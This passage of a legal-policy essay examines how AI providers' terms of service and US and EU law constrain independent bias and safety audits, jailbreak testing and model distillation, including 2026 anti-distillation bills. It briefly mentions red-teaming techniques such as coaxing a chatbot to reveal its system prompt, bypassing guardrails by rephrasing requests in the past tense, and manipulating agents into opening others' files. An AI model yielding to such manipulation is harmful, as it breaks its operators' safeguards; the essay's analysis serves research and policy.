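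Anthropic also treats its app and API differently, but its wording differs from OpenAI's in a way that could decide a case. OpenAI's consumer clause concerns extraction. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid scraping in one clause and, in another, forbid *access* "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission. If a script typed questions into the app while a person copied out the answers, Anthropic's access clause would plainly apply. Under OpenAI's terms, one could argue that the extraction is manual, although a cautious lawyer wouldn't want to rely on this.

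Both companies also require accurate account information. Anthropic's API customers must answer reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, and the Usage Policy forbids creating several accounts to avoid detection. These rules create a problem for anyone who wants to see what ordinary users see. An auditor who rotated runs among new anonymous accounts on Claude, as Wang and colleagues did in their study, would have trouble explaining how this differs from what the policy prohibits.

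### Probing the system and its safeguards

The consumer terms of both companies forbid reverse engineering in the usual software sense, such as decompiling or trying to discover source code. This is mostly irrelevant to someone who sends a chatbot questions and counts the answers. OpenAI's business agreement defines reverse engineering more broadly, to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. The agreement does not define model extraction. The term would exclude black-box testing if it means copying a model's parameters or abilities, but it would cover much auditing if it means inferring things about a hidden system from its responses.

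I think the first reading is much more natural, though some cases are borderline, such as Harvey and colleagues' proposal to coax a chatbot into revealing its system prompt. The prompt is arguably an underlying component. The researcher would also be tricking the model into ignoring an instruction to keep the prompt secret, which involves a different clause.

OpenAI forbids users of both the app and the API to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's policy has an equivalent ban on jailbreaking without its authorisation. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training, and safety researchers do it to find out whether the safeguards work. An auditor who asks once for something dangerous and records the refusal has not bypassed a safeguard, but one who tries twenty disguised versions of the request has done what these clauses describe,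 even if the only result is a table of success rates.

Anthropic's rules on hacking make an exception for security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, and its rules on surveillance and censorship make one for journalism and authorised security research. The list of platform abuses, which includes the bans on jailbreaking and training, has no such exception, so researchers have to ask for permission first. Under the policy, running into an automatic block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

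Several other clauses restrict research more or less by accident. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid passing off outputs as human writing, which would rule out some experiments where participants must not know that a machine wrote the text. Anthropic prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, so someone testing how Claude responds to an abusive user would have to argue that the cruelty was needed. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to get round the terms of other services, so a journalist who has Claude collect answers from the ChatGPT app through a web browser could break both companies' rules.

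### Publishing the results

A ban on publishing benchmarks is the most direct contractual restriction on auditing, because it lets customers test a product but not publish the results. The idea comes from database software. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database performed badly. Oracle then added a licence clause that barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and other software companies adopted similar ones. People in the industry still call them DeWitt clauses.

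Some smaller AI services, including the video generator Luma and the model-hosting service Fireworks, restrict benchmarking in their terms. OpenAI's consumer terms, business agreement and service terms do not ban it, and neither do Anthropic's API terms. Publishing a bias audit or a ranking of these companies' chatbots therefore does not in itself breach those terms.

Two clauses come closer than they should to restricting independent audits. The first is the "No Publicity" clause in OpenAI's business agreement. Without written permission, neither party may use the other's name on its websites or in its media, or make public statements about their relationship. The heading suggests that the clause is about marketing and implied endorsements. Read literally, it would also stop a newspaper with an API account from printing OpenAI's name without permission, which nobody can have intended. OpenAI's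 Sharing & Publication Policy, which is part of the agreement, supports the narrower reading. In the 2022 version, OpenAI welcomed research publications about its API, including work on safety and bias.

The part about relationships is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who announces that OpenAI has suspended the laboratory's account is making a public statement about the customer's relationship with OpenAI. If researchers or their universities' lawyers take the clause seriously, some suspensions may never become public.

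Anthropic's consumer terms forbid any other conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A good critical audit harms a company's reputation. The clause is worded broadly enough to include an accurate but damaging news story, and Anthropic decides what it reasonably believes. Because the clause appears in a list of forbidden uses of the service, a reader could instead take it to cover only conduct such as generating offensive material in Claude's name. The API terms contain no equivalent, which gives a critic of Claude another reason to prefer the API.

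OpenAI's service terms also create a small obstacle for broadcasters. Users may not distribute ChatGPT's spoken answers as standalone recordings, and may use them only for non-commercial purposes. A newspaper can quote what ChatGPT wrote, but a commercial radio station would have difficulty airing ChatGPT's spoken answers to a distressed teenager, even though the tone of voice may be important to the story.

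Ownership of the outputs is rarely an obstacle for auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign whatever rights they have in text outputs to the customer, and their business contracts treat outputs as the customer's confidential information rather than the provider's. But Anthropic's assignment, unlike OpenAI's, is subject to the customer's compliance with the terms. An auditor who jailbreaks Claude without permission may therefore have a weaker claim to the resulting dataset than one who does the same to ChatGPT.

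### Suspension and liability

Most of these ambiguities will never reach a judge, because a provider can close an account long before a court decides what the clauses mean or whether to uphold them. For research, the power to suspend accounts probably matters more than the exact wording of any ban.

OpenAI has broadened its power to suspend business customers. Under its older terms, policy violations justified suspension only if they were repeated or material, and OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the problem first. Under the May 2025 agreement, any violation of the agreement or the policies is enough. OpenAI still promises reasonable efforts to give notice, but may skip it where necessary.

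Under the US government version of the terms, OpenAI may suspend access only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. Breaking the terms is not sufficient grounds for suspension. A federal agency that tests ChatGPT under this contract is therefore better protected than a university running the same tests. OpenAI can therefore accept a narrower clause when a customer has enough bargaining power to get one.

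Anthropic needs less certainty before it acts. It may suspend an API customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken its rules, and the Usage Policy requires only a suspected violation. The policy also lists milder responses, such as warnings and throttling. Anthropic can end an API contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and it reserves the right to suspend access to the consumer app at any time without notice. An auditor who has followed every rule can still lose access halfway through a six-month study.

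OpenAI's consumer terms fall in between. The company must "determine" that a user broke the rules, that the law requires action, or that the user's activity could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. Users can appeal to its support team.

Customers' financial risk also differs between the two companies. OpenAI's business agreement normally bars each side from claiming lost profits from the other, but makes an exception when a customer breaches the nine restrictions. A separate cap limits damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, unless there was wilful misconduct. A group that has spent $500 on API calls would ordinarily risk about $500, but OpenAI could at least argue for more if the group deliberately bypassed safeguards. Anthropic's API terms have no comparable exception for breaking the use restrictions, though customers who break them must cover any resulting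 claims that other people bring against Anthropic.

On liability, Anthropic's terms are stricter than OpenAI's for individuals. OpenAI requires only businesses and organisations to cover its costs from third-party claims. Anthropic's consumer terms make every user responsible for the company's losses and legal fees if they breach the terms, as far as the law allows. A staff reporter may have an employer who would pay, but a freelancer probably doesn't.

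### A bias audit through the API

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms clearly allow most of the hypothetical university audit, which sends each provider 20,000 prompts about deposits and pay rises and varies only the name. The group may send the requests by script, store the answers, have another model grade them and publish the ranking. It does not train a model or request anything dangerous. It must register honestly, use its own API key and stay within its rate limit.

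The same audit would be a breach if the group divided the requests among extra accounts to finish sooner. It would also be a breach if, without the authorisation that Anthropic's Usage Policy requires, the group trained a classifier on Claude's answers to speed up the grading. OpenAI, however, would allow a private classifier trained on GPT's answers.

It is unclear whether the group may release the full set of answers. The group owns them, and no clause forbids publishing them. But Anthropic's terms bar API customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to build a competing model, and a public dataset of 20,000 Claude answers could help someone do that. Publishing data so that others can check a result does not seem to count as supporting an attempt the group knows nothing about. A worried university might still publish only the scores, and then readers could not check the grading.

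The terms affect safety audits differently from bias audits. A group that measures how often disguised requests get past a model's safeguards is deliberately trying to bypass them. Both companies forbid this, and a group testing Anthropic's safeguards could avoid a breach only by getting Anthropic's permission.

### A journalist's test of the consumer app

A journalist wants to know whether ChatGPT and Claude give men and women different advice about asking for a raise. Because the public uses the apps, the journalist writes a program that opens each app, enters 1,000 prompts and saves the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms clearly forbid this, even though the test is small, the journalist pays for a subscription, and nobody will train a model on the results.

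Typing the prompts and copying the answers by hand avoids the bans on automation. At a minute each, 1,000 prompts take about 17 hours per app, which a determined reporter could manage in a few days. With 500 answers for each sex, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the test could detect a large bias but not a small one. Matching the university's 20,000 prompts would take over eight working weeks per app. The story is therefore still possible under the terms, but only for effects large enough to find by hand.

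Using the API would solve the problem of scale, but an editor would be right to object to a headline about ChatGPT based on tests of something else. Buying a business version of ChatGPT would bring the journalist under the more permissive extraction clause, but most readers don't use that version.

Creating a false identity to avoid special treatment would breach the requirement for accurate account details. No clause in ChatGPT's consumer terms forbids the journalist from publishing. Claude's terms may forbid it, depending on how the clause on reputational harm is read.

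Testing Claude through its app can also make a repeat of the test less informative, because Anthropic may train on conversations it flags for safety review, even when the user has opted out. A reporter who tests how Claude handles alarming requests may therefore be adding the questions to the training data for later versions. Anthropic promises API customers that it won't train on their content.

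### An academic who trains and releases a small model

Suppose an academic collects 50,000 answers from a commercial model, trains a small open model on them and puts it online for anyone to download. Neither company's terms exempt academic or non-commercial work, so whether they forbid this depends on the provider and on what the small model does.

A general-purpose chatbot is the riskiest kind of model to train on OpenAI's outputs, because people could use it instead of ChatGPT, even if it performs worse. The contract sets no minimum size and requires no lost sales, so an academic's free research model with a few hundred users could still count as competing. A model that only predicts crop yields from weather reports looks safe by comparison. Most research models fall between these two, and the contract doesn't define where competition begins.

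The Usage Policy forbids training either model on Claude's outputs unless Anthropic has authorised it. The help article suggests that the rule may be looser for the crop model, but not for the chatbot. Under DeepSeek's 2025 terms, the academic could have trained and released either model.

This restriction also makes it harder to test the providers' own arguments. An academic could distill a commercial model and compare the student's refusals with the teacher's, which would supply the measurements missing from the Frontier Model Forum's warning about lost safeguards. The comparison would be informative only if the student were a capable general chatbot, the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic least want outsiders to train.

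## Whether the terms can be enforced

A provider whose customer breaks the terms does not necessarily have a case it could win. The fullest American analysis comes from Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. (Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.) They reported that no model developer had yet asked a court for damages or an injunction over such terms. No provider appears to have sued over distillation since, despite the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Any forecast of how a suit would go therefore rests on cases about other things, such as scraped social media posts, song lyrics and a police database. On that evidence, a provider's options look roughly like this:

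| Route | Against a distiller with false accounts | Against an auditor with an honest account |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in outputs | Very weak | Very weak |
| Contract | Plausible but contested | Plausible for automation or jailbreaking, weak for publishing a review |
| Anti-hacking law | Stronger if the distiller returns after a ban | Weak until the provider revokes access |
| Trade secrets | Plausible but untested | Weak |
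| Ban on circumventing access controls | Weak | Weak |
| Closing the account | Immediate, but distillers open new ones | Immediate and usually effective |

### Copyright in the outputs

Copyright would be the most powerful tool, because it binds everyone who copies a work, even if they never agreed to the terms. But American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register material that a model produced from a prompt alone. It compares the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user says what to depict but doesn't control how it is depicted. If anyone has a claim, it is probably a user who wrote an unusually creative prompt or heavily reworked the result.

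Providers also assign to customers whatever rights they have in the outputs. Anthropic could argue that a customer who broke its terms never received those rights, but this argument would help little if Anthropic had no rights to assign.

### Contract, and the argument that copyright law overrides it

US courts usually enforce online terms that users clicked to accept, and often enforce terms linked conspicuously beside a sign-in button. Henderson and Lemley think ChatGPT and Claude meet this low standard. Someone who uses a service without an account has a better defence. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Facebook's terms did not prohibit a data company from scraping public pages while logged out. This defence rarely helps auditors of AI models, because API access requires an account.

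Henderson and Lemley argue that federal copyright law may override these terms. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule known as express pre-emption. To decide whether a claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Pre-emption generally covers material that copyright leaves unprotected, such as facts, because a company could otherwise use a contract to restrict what Congress left free to use. A ban on training a rival model with outputs is in substance a ban on copying them and making something new from them, so the provider would be using a contract to obtain a copyright it does not have.

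Appeals courts disagree about whether a contract can fail for this reason. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came with a database and barred commercial use. It reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everybody. Many courts follow this approach. In 2022, however, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was really claiming control over copying. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same scenario.

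They also rely on conflict pre-emption, which displaces state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued a business that collected and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claims, writing that X "would entrench its own private copyright system". X's users had given it a licence to publish their posts, but no right to stop others from copying them. X's terms would have prevented people from relying on fair use, the right to copy for certain purposes without permission. They would also have restricted the use of material that copyright does not protect, such as user names and likes.

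All three objections apply fairly well to AI developers. They do not own their models' outputs, they tell customers that the customers own them, and they defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use.

Providers have good replies, though. A survey of the case law that Henderson and Lemley cite counts the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, among the courts that follow *ProCD*, although Henderson and Lemley say it "perhaps" takes the other side. The Genius decision is an unpublished order that does not bind later panels, and a single trial judge decided *X Corp.*

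The facts also differ, because Google and Bright Data took text that was already on the web, whereas a model provider spends computing power to produce each answer for a customer who has accepted its terms and often paid. A condition on using that service is easier to distinguish from copyright. This may help Anthropic, whose clause restricts access to Claude as well as the use of outputs. Judge Alsup also distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, and a large company's agreement for API access could be that kind of contract.

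Another reply relies on Henderson and Lemley's own premise that outputs have no author. A court might decide that authorless outputs are outside the subject matter of copyright, in which case section 301 would not apply. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned this way about ideas in 2004. Henderson and Lemley call that decision an outlier and point out that section 301 still covers facts, which have no human author either. But they acknowledge that no court has settled the question for machine-written text.

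The later history of *hiQ v. LinkedIn* also favours providers. hiQ, an analytics company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, won a well-known ruling on anti-hacking law in 2022. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. The case ended when hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

I find the pre-emption argument persuasive against a clause that bans training on outputs, but it helps auditors much less than it first seems to, because bans on automated access, extra accounts and jailbreaking concern how a customer treats the provider's systems and have little to do with copying text. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to uphold terms about responsible use more often than terms about competition, and similar reasoning would protect these bans. A company that trained a rival model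 could therefore have a defence to the anti-distillation term, while a journalist who automated the ChatGPT app would have no defence to the ban on automation.

Competition law gives distillers a further defence. Courts let a company refuse to deal with rivals, but they are warier when it deals only with customers who agree not to compete. California, whose law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard American contracts, voids most non-compete clauses for employees. But its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a restraint between businesses is void only if it is unreasonable. A provider would argue its restraint is modest, since the customer can still build a competitor from other data.

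Even a provider that won a breach claim might recover little, because it would have to prove its losses, and lost sales are hard to estimate. The same difficulty weakens the public case against distillation. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. If the university in the hypothetical audit published its 100,000 answers, and a laboratory that had never held an account trained a model on them, the providers would have no contract claim against the laboratory and only a doubtful one against the university.

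Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason developers have not sued. Developers have themselves collected text from websites whose terms forbid it. A developer that sued and won would strengthen the terms that publishers want to enforce against it, but if it lost, its own terms would be much weaker.

### Bans on publishing benchmarks

The law protects people who publish a test better than people who run one. In 2003 the New York Attorney General won a case against Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. The company told buyers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent, and had demanded a retraction from the magazine *Network World* over an unfavourable review of its firewall. A state court barred the company's notice as deceptive because it referred to "rules and regulations", which could make buyers think the ban had legal authority beyond the company's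 own wishes. The court did not hold that every benchmark ban is void, so it might have allowed a clearly worded one.

Congress went further in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop an individual customer from publishing a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of goods or services. The natural reading of "performance assessment" includes benchmarks. The Act therefore gives an individual subscriber a strong argument against a DeWitt clause, and against any reading of Anthropic's reputational-harm clause that would forbid an honest critical article about Claude.

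The Act has some gaps. It covers individuals who are party to a form contract, so a university that signs in its own name may not be protected. It leaves confidentiality duties over trade secrets in place. It also does not create a right to run the test, so a provider could accept that a reporter may publish the results and still object to the script that collected them.

In that situation the reporter would probably owe little in damages. In the 1990s, reporters for the TV network ABC lied to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed unsanitary practices. A jury awarded Food Lion over $5 million, nearly all of it punitive damages for fraud, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $315,000. In 1999 an appeals court threw out the fraud claim because Food Lion had not shown that relying on the lies had injured it. That left only $2 in damages. The court also held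 that Food Lion could not recover losses caused by the broadcast without meeting the strict constitutional standard for defamation. A provider that sought damages for the publication of an accurate audit would have to meet the same standard.

### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) frightens researchers more than contract law does because violating it can be a crime. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who "exceed" the authorisation they have. For years, some courts held that people exceeded their authorisation merely by using a website in ways its owner had forbidden.

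*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the ruling whose facts most resemble an AI audit. Researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, although the sites' terms banned false information. They sued the US government because they feared prosecution. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were not criminal. The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves the websites free to sue for breach of contract.

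The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he could lawfully use for police work. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, and that using permitted parts for a bad purpose is not enough. It worried that the broader reading would turn ordinary breaches of website terms into crimes.

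Henderson and Lemley conclude that a provider can no longer base a CFAA claim on a breach of its terms alone. That is probably right but stated a little too firmly, because the Supreme Court left open, in a footnote in Van Buren v. United States, whether a contract can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit applied *Van Buren* to scraping and found that the CFAA probably does not cover pages that anyone can view without a password. Most audits happen behind a login, so an older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is a more useful warning. The court held that breaking a site's terms is not enough on its own for liability. But after Facebook told Power Ventures to stay out and blocked its IP address, the company violated the CFAA by getting around the block.

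An honest auditor therefore faces little legal risk under the CFAA until the provider revokes access. The provider's case becomes much stronger if a university group loses its account halfway through a study and quietly opens another to finish, or if a distiller returns through a reseller after a ban.

Some scholars argue that a person who jailbreaks a model, getting past its refusal, has entered a part of the system that was off limits. Henderson and Lemley think it a stretch to call persuasive questions hacking. A user who rewords a request as an exercise for a cybersecurity class has not stolen a password or broken through a barrier in the code. Their view seems right for ordinary prompts, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who manipulates an AI agent into opening somebody else's files.

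### Trade secrets

Henderson and Lemley do not expect trade secret law to help providers much. A provider that shows its outputs to the public can treat them as secret only if the people who see them have an enforceable duty to keep them secret, and federal law expressly allows reverse engineering. If a provider could remove that permission with standard terms, it would have a stronger right than the one Congress created.

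But federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and opening accounts fraudulently could qualify. A provider would probably cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a business that sold life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote on its website, but a rival had used software to collect more than 43 million. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so large a share of the underlying database could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. Similarly, a single answer from Claude is not a secret, but millions might reveal how the model solves problems. No court appears to have decided whether such a collection of answers would be a trade secret.

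This theory is weak against a black-box audit of bias or refusals, because such an audit records answers that any customer could get. An auditor who extracts a chatbot's system prompt takes a larger risk. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used false credentials and trick prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt.

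### Circumventing access controls

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it can apply even to people who never infringe the copyright. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions, and in the 2024 round it considered one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office about that request, and Henderson and Lemley count the department among those who called for exemptions.

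The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office thought that bypassing a model's guardrails was not circumvention under section 1201, so researchers did not need an exemption. It also found that much of the harm researchers described came from the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not stop a provider from closing a researcher's account.

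The request failed, but the Office's reasoning helps researchers, since a provider that threatens an auditor under section 1201 must now explain why the Office was wrong. A court could still disagree with the Office. Henderson and Lemley add that guardrails are too weak to count as access controls, as users have bypassed some by rephrasing a request in the past tense. They also think developers would avoid the argument, because a developer claiming that its guardrails protect copyrighted works would have to say that its model stores such works, as the writers and publishers suing it allege.

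Encrypting reasoning traces looks more like a true access control. But section 1201 protects access controls only for copyrighted works, and a model-generated trace is probably not copyrighted.

### How European law differs

In the European Union, auditors would have a weaker argument that copyright law overrides a contract. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a price-comparison website that took flight data from Ryanair's site in breach of its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that if database law does not protect the data, the user rights in that law do not apply either, so the law would not stop Ryanair from restricting use by contract. A company may therefore have more freedom to restrict the use of data by contract when it has no property right in that data, which is almost the reverse of Henderson and Lemley's argument.

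The same reasoning could undermine a protection for academics. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, universities and other research organisations may copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access, and providers cannot remove this right by contract. But if a chatbot's answers are not protected works, a provider could argue that the right does not apply to them.

The EU, unlike the United States, also has a special right for companies that invest in building databases. It protects investment in gathering existing material but generally not in creating new data, so it doesn't apply well to model outputs. Another directive lets lawful users of software observe, study and test how it works, whatever their contract says. This would help auditors, but it doesn't cover chatbots. It applies to people with the right to use a copy of a program, and a ChatGPT user only sends requests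 to OpenAI's computers.

The EU's trade secrets directive gives journalists more protection, through an exception for freedom of expression and the media. The EU's directive on computer crime also says that a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability when it is the only reason access was unauthorised. This gives researchers roughly the same reassurance as *Sandvig*. European consumers can also challenge unfair standard terms, but someone who tests a model for work usually does not count as a consumer.

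### What Washington did about distillation in 2026

Most of the activity came from Congress, but no distillation law had resulted by mid-November. The leading proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the White House science office issued a memorandum about foreign distillation campaigns the day after the vote. China called the American accusations groundless, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

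In June the bill's sponsor offered it again as an amendment, with the same definition of the offence (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). In August senators from both parties proposed the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (U.S. Senate, 2026).

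Both bills target a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. The government would identify foreign attackers and publish their names.

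The bills differ mainly in whether the government must then act against an attacker. Under the House bill, officials would vote on whether to add the attacker to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies and people on it, and the president could impose sanctions. The BLADE Act would require both the listing and the sanctions, although the president could waive them in the national interest.

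Neither bill exempts research or evaluation. Both describe authorised model training as a legitimate research method, but the provider's terms determine what is authorised. An audit that doesn't train a model falls outside the definition. The BLADE Act targets foreign persons, a category that expressly excludes anyone located in the United States.

Foreign researchers have more reason to worry. The bills name China and Russia but cover any foreign person who carries out such an attack, even if the other model doesn't compete with the original. A university group in Toronto that trained a small grading model on Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission could arguably be covered. The wording doesn't rule out US sanctions on Canadian academics for this, though they seem very unlikely.

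Officials could also infer the purpose of extraction from the volume, structure and timing of requests, their focus on particular abilities, and the coordinated use of several accounts. An audit can produce the same patterns. An auditor on the public list might struggle to rebut the accusation, because officials may not publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's consent.

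Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but objects to making federal sanctions depend on private contracts that companies often change. Maldonado would instead target intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would add safe harbours for academic research and security testing. Maldonado also argues that Congress should require a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Providers would lose very little from these changes, since the campaigns they complain of most involved thousands of false accounts.

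In October a bipartisan group proposed a gentler measure, under which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The executive branch had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026). In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress on 15 November to pass the House bill. Five days later a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

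### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

Henderson and Lemley regard closing accounts, which needs no lawsuit, as the practical way to enforce terms on closed models. A researcher who lost access would have to sue to get it back. The copyright pre-emption argument would be of little use, because it is a defence against a breach-of-contract claim and does not oblige a company to keep serving a customer.

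Losing an account does more harm to a researcher who follows the rules than to a distiller with thousands of accounts, who can continue after losing some of them. A doctoral student who loses their only account may lose the study and, after *Power Ventures*, would be taking a legal risk by opening another account.

The terms also make it harder for a customer to challenge the provider. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools, all of which had terms. A substantial majority required customers to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction, and 51% included an arbitration clause, which generally sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The terms also commonly capped damages. An overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time, so if a court struck down a clause, the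 provider could rewrite it for everyone within days.

Arbitration clauses were less common than in other online contracts, 66% of which had them in an earlier survey. But even a researcher who can go to court has little to gain, because the likely result is a restored account some years after the study was due.

People also obey clauses that no court would uphold. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research that terms can still deter people after the law has voided them, and Henderson and Lemley cite a finding that people feel bound even by contracts the law wouldn't enforce. Consistent with this, some AI researchers have described training on a rival's outputs as "stealing", and one reportedly left Google over it. Henderson and Lemley also say that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, alleging that the researchers had broken the terms by distilling models.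 Henderson and Lemley don't name the companies or the researchers, so it is hard to judge how common such threats are.

A university lawyer who reads the terms before a study begins may never analyse pre-emption. The lawyer sees a possible breach, an untested defence and a provider that can end the project overnight, and can easily advise the group to choose another model. Newman and Sawicki propose that lawmakers penalise companies for using certain one-sided terms, since voiding them may not be enough. Penalties might lead companies to drop some terms they could not enforce, but a provider could still close the group's account.

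## Reported suspensions, refusals and surveys of researchers

Providers close the accounts of people who test their products, but the public evidence rarely shows which term the tester broke. The best-documented cases involve a competitor, a litigant and a researcher studying a television. The evidence that providers have mistaken independent audits for distillation is anonymous or second-hand.

| Case | Documentation | Independent auditor? | Link to distillation |
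|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ends OpenAI's access to Claude, 2025 | Strong: both companies commented publicly | No, a competitor | Ban on building competing products |
| OpenAI says *The New York Times* hacked its product, 2024 | Strong: OpenAI said so in court | Partly: a newspaper gathering evidence for its own lawsuit | None |
| OpenAI closes a security researcher's account, 2026 | Strong: OpenAI apologised by email | No, the researcher was studying a television | None |
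| OpenAI warns users who ask about hidden reasoning, 2024 | Fairly strong: one recipient's email is public | Unclear, but one recipient worked in AI security | Probable |
| Midjourney suspends the artist Reid Southen, by early 2024 | Moderate: first-hand, without Midjourney's side | Yes | None known |
| Restrictions limit a test of health chatbots, 2026 | Moderate: first-hand, with few details | Yes | Indirect, through limits on automation |
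| OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspend researchers, by 2024 | Weak: no details | Yes | Unknown |
| AI companies threaten researchers over alleged distillation | Weak: no names | Probably | Direct |
| Anthropic accuses a customer of distillation, November 2026 | Very weak: one anonymous post | No, a company testing its own software | Direct |
| Anthropic bans an account over evaluation software, 2026 | Very weak: a second-hand tweet | Unknown | Unknown |

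### Testers who lost access or received threats

The most specific complaint from an independent tester is Southen's. He and a co-author tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material, and in January 2024 they published an article about its "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

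Southen is a co-author of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, so the paper does not independently confirm his account. Without an explanation from Midjourney, it is unclear whether the company objected to the research, the images or the extra accounts. The suspensions made the test more expensive but did not stop Southen from publishing. Longpre and colleagues add that Midjourney introduced penalties for such research into its terms. However, the clause they quote applies to people who "knowingly infringe" someone's intellectual property, which would cover an auditor only if producing an infringing image as evidence counts as infringement.

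Longpre and colleagues knew of similar suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Inflection, though Midjourney suspended researchers most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell how many accounts the companies suspended, what the researchers had been doing, or whether they got their access back.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI over the use of its articles and prompted OpenAI's models to gather evidence. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI tried to have the suit dismissed by alleging that this research amounted to hacking. The allegation did not end the case, in which the Justice Department was still siding with OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI's response shows that a provider may call adversarial prompting "hacking" when the results are damaging. A freelance journalist, who is less able than a large newspaper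 to pay lawyers, might drop a story after such an allegation.

OpenAI's warnings in September 2024 are more closely connected to distillation. The company had recently released o1-preview, a model that hid its reasoning traces. Some users who asked the model about its reasoning received an email saying that they could lose access after further violations. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) reproduces the email to Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla programmes that reward people for finding flaws in AI systems. OpenAI hid the traces partly for competitive advantage, so it was probably trying to prevent copying, among other things. The email shows that OpenAI threatened someone who worked in AI security, but not that he was conducting an audit or that OpenAI carried out the threat.

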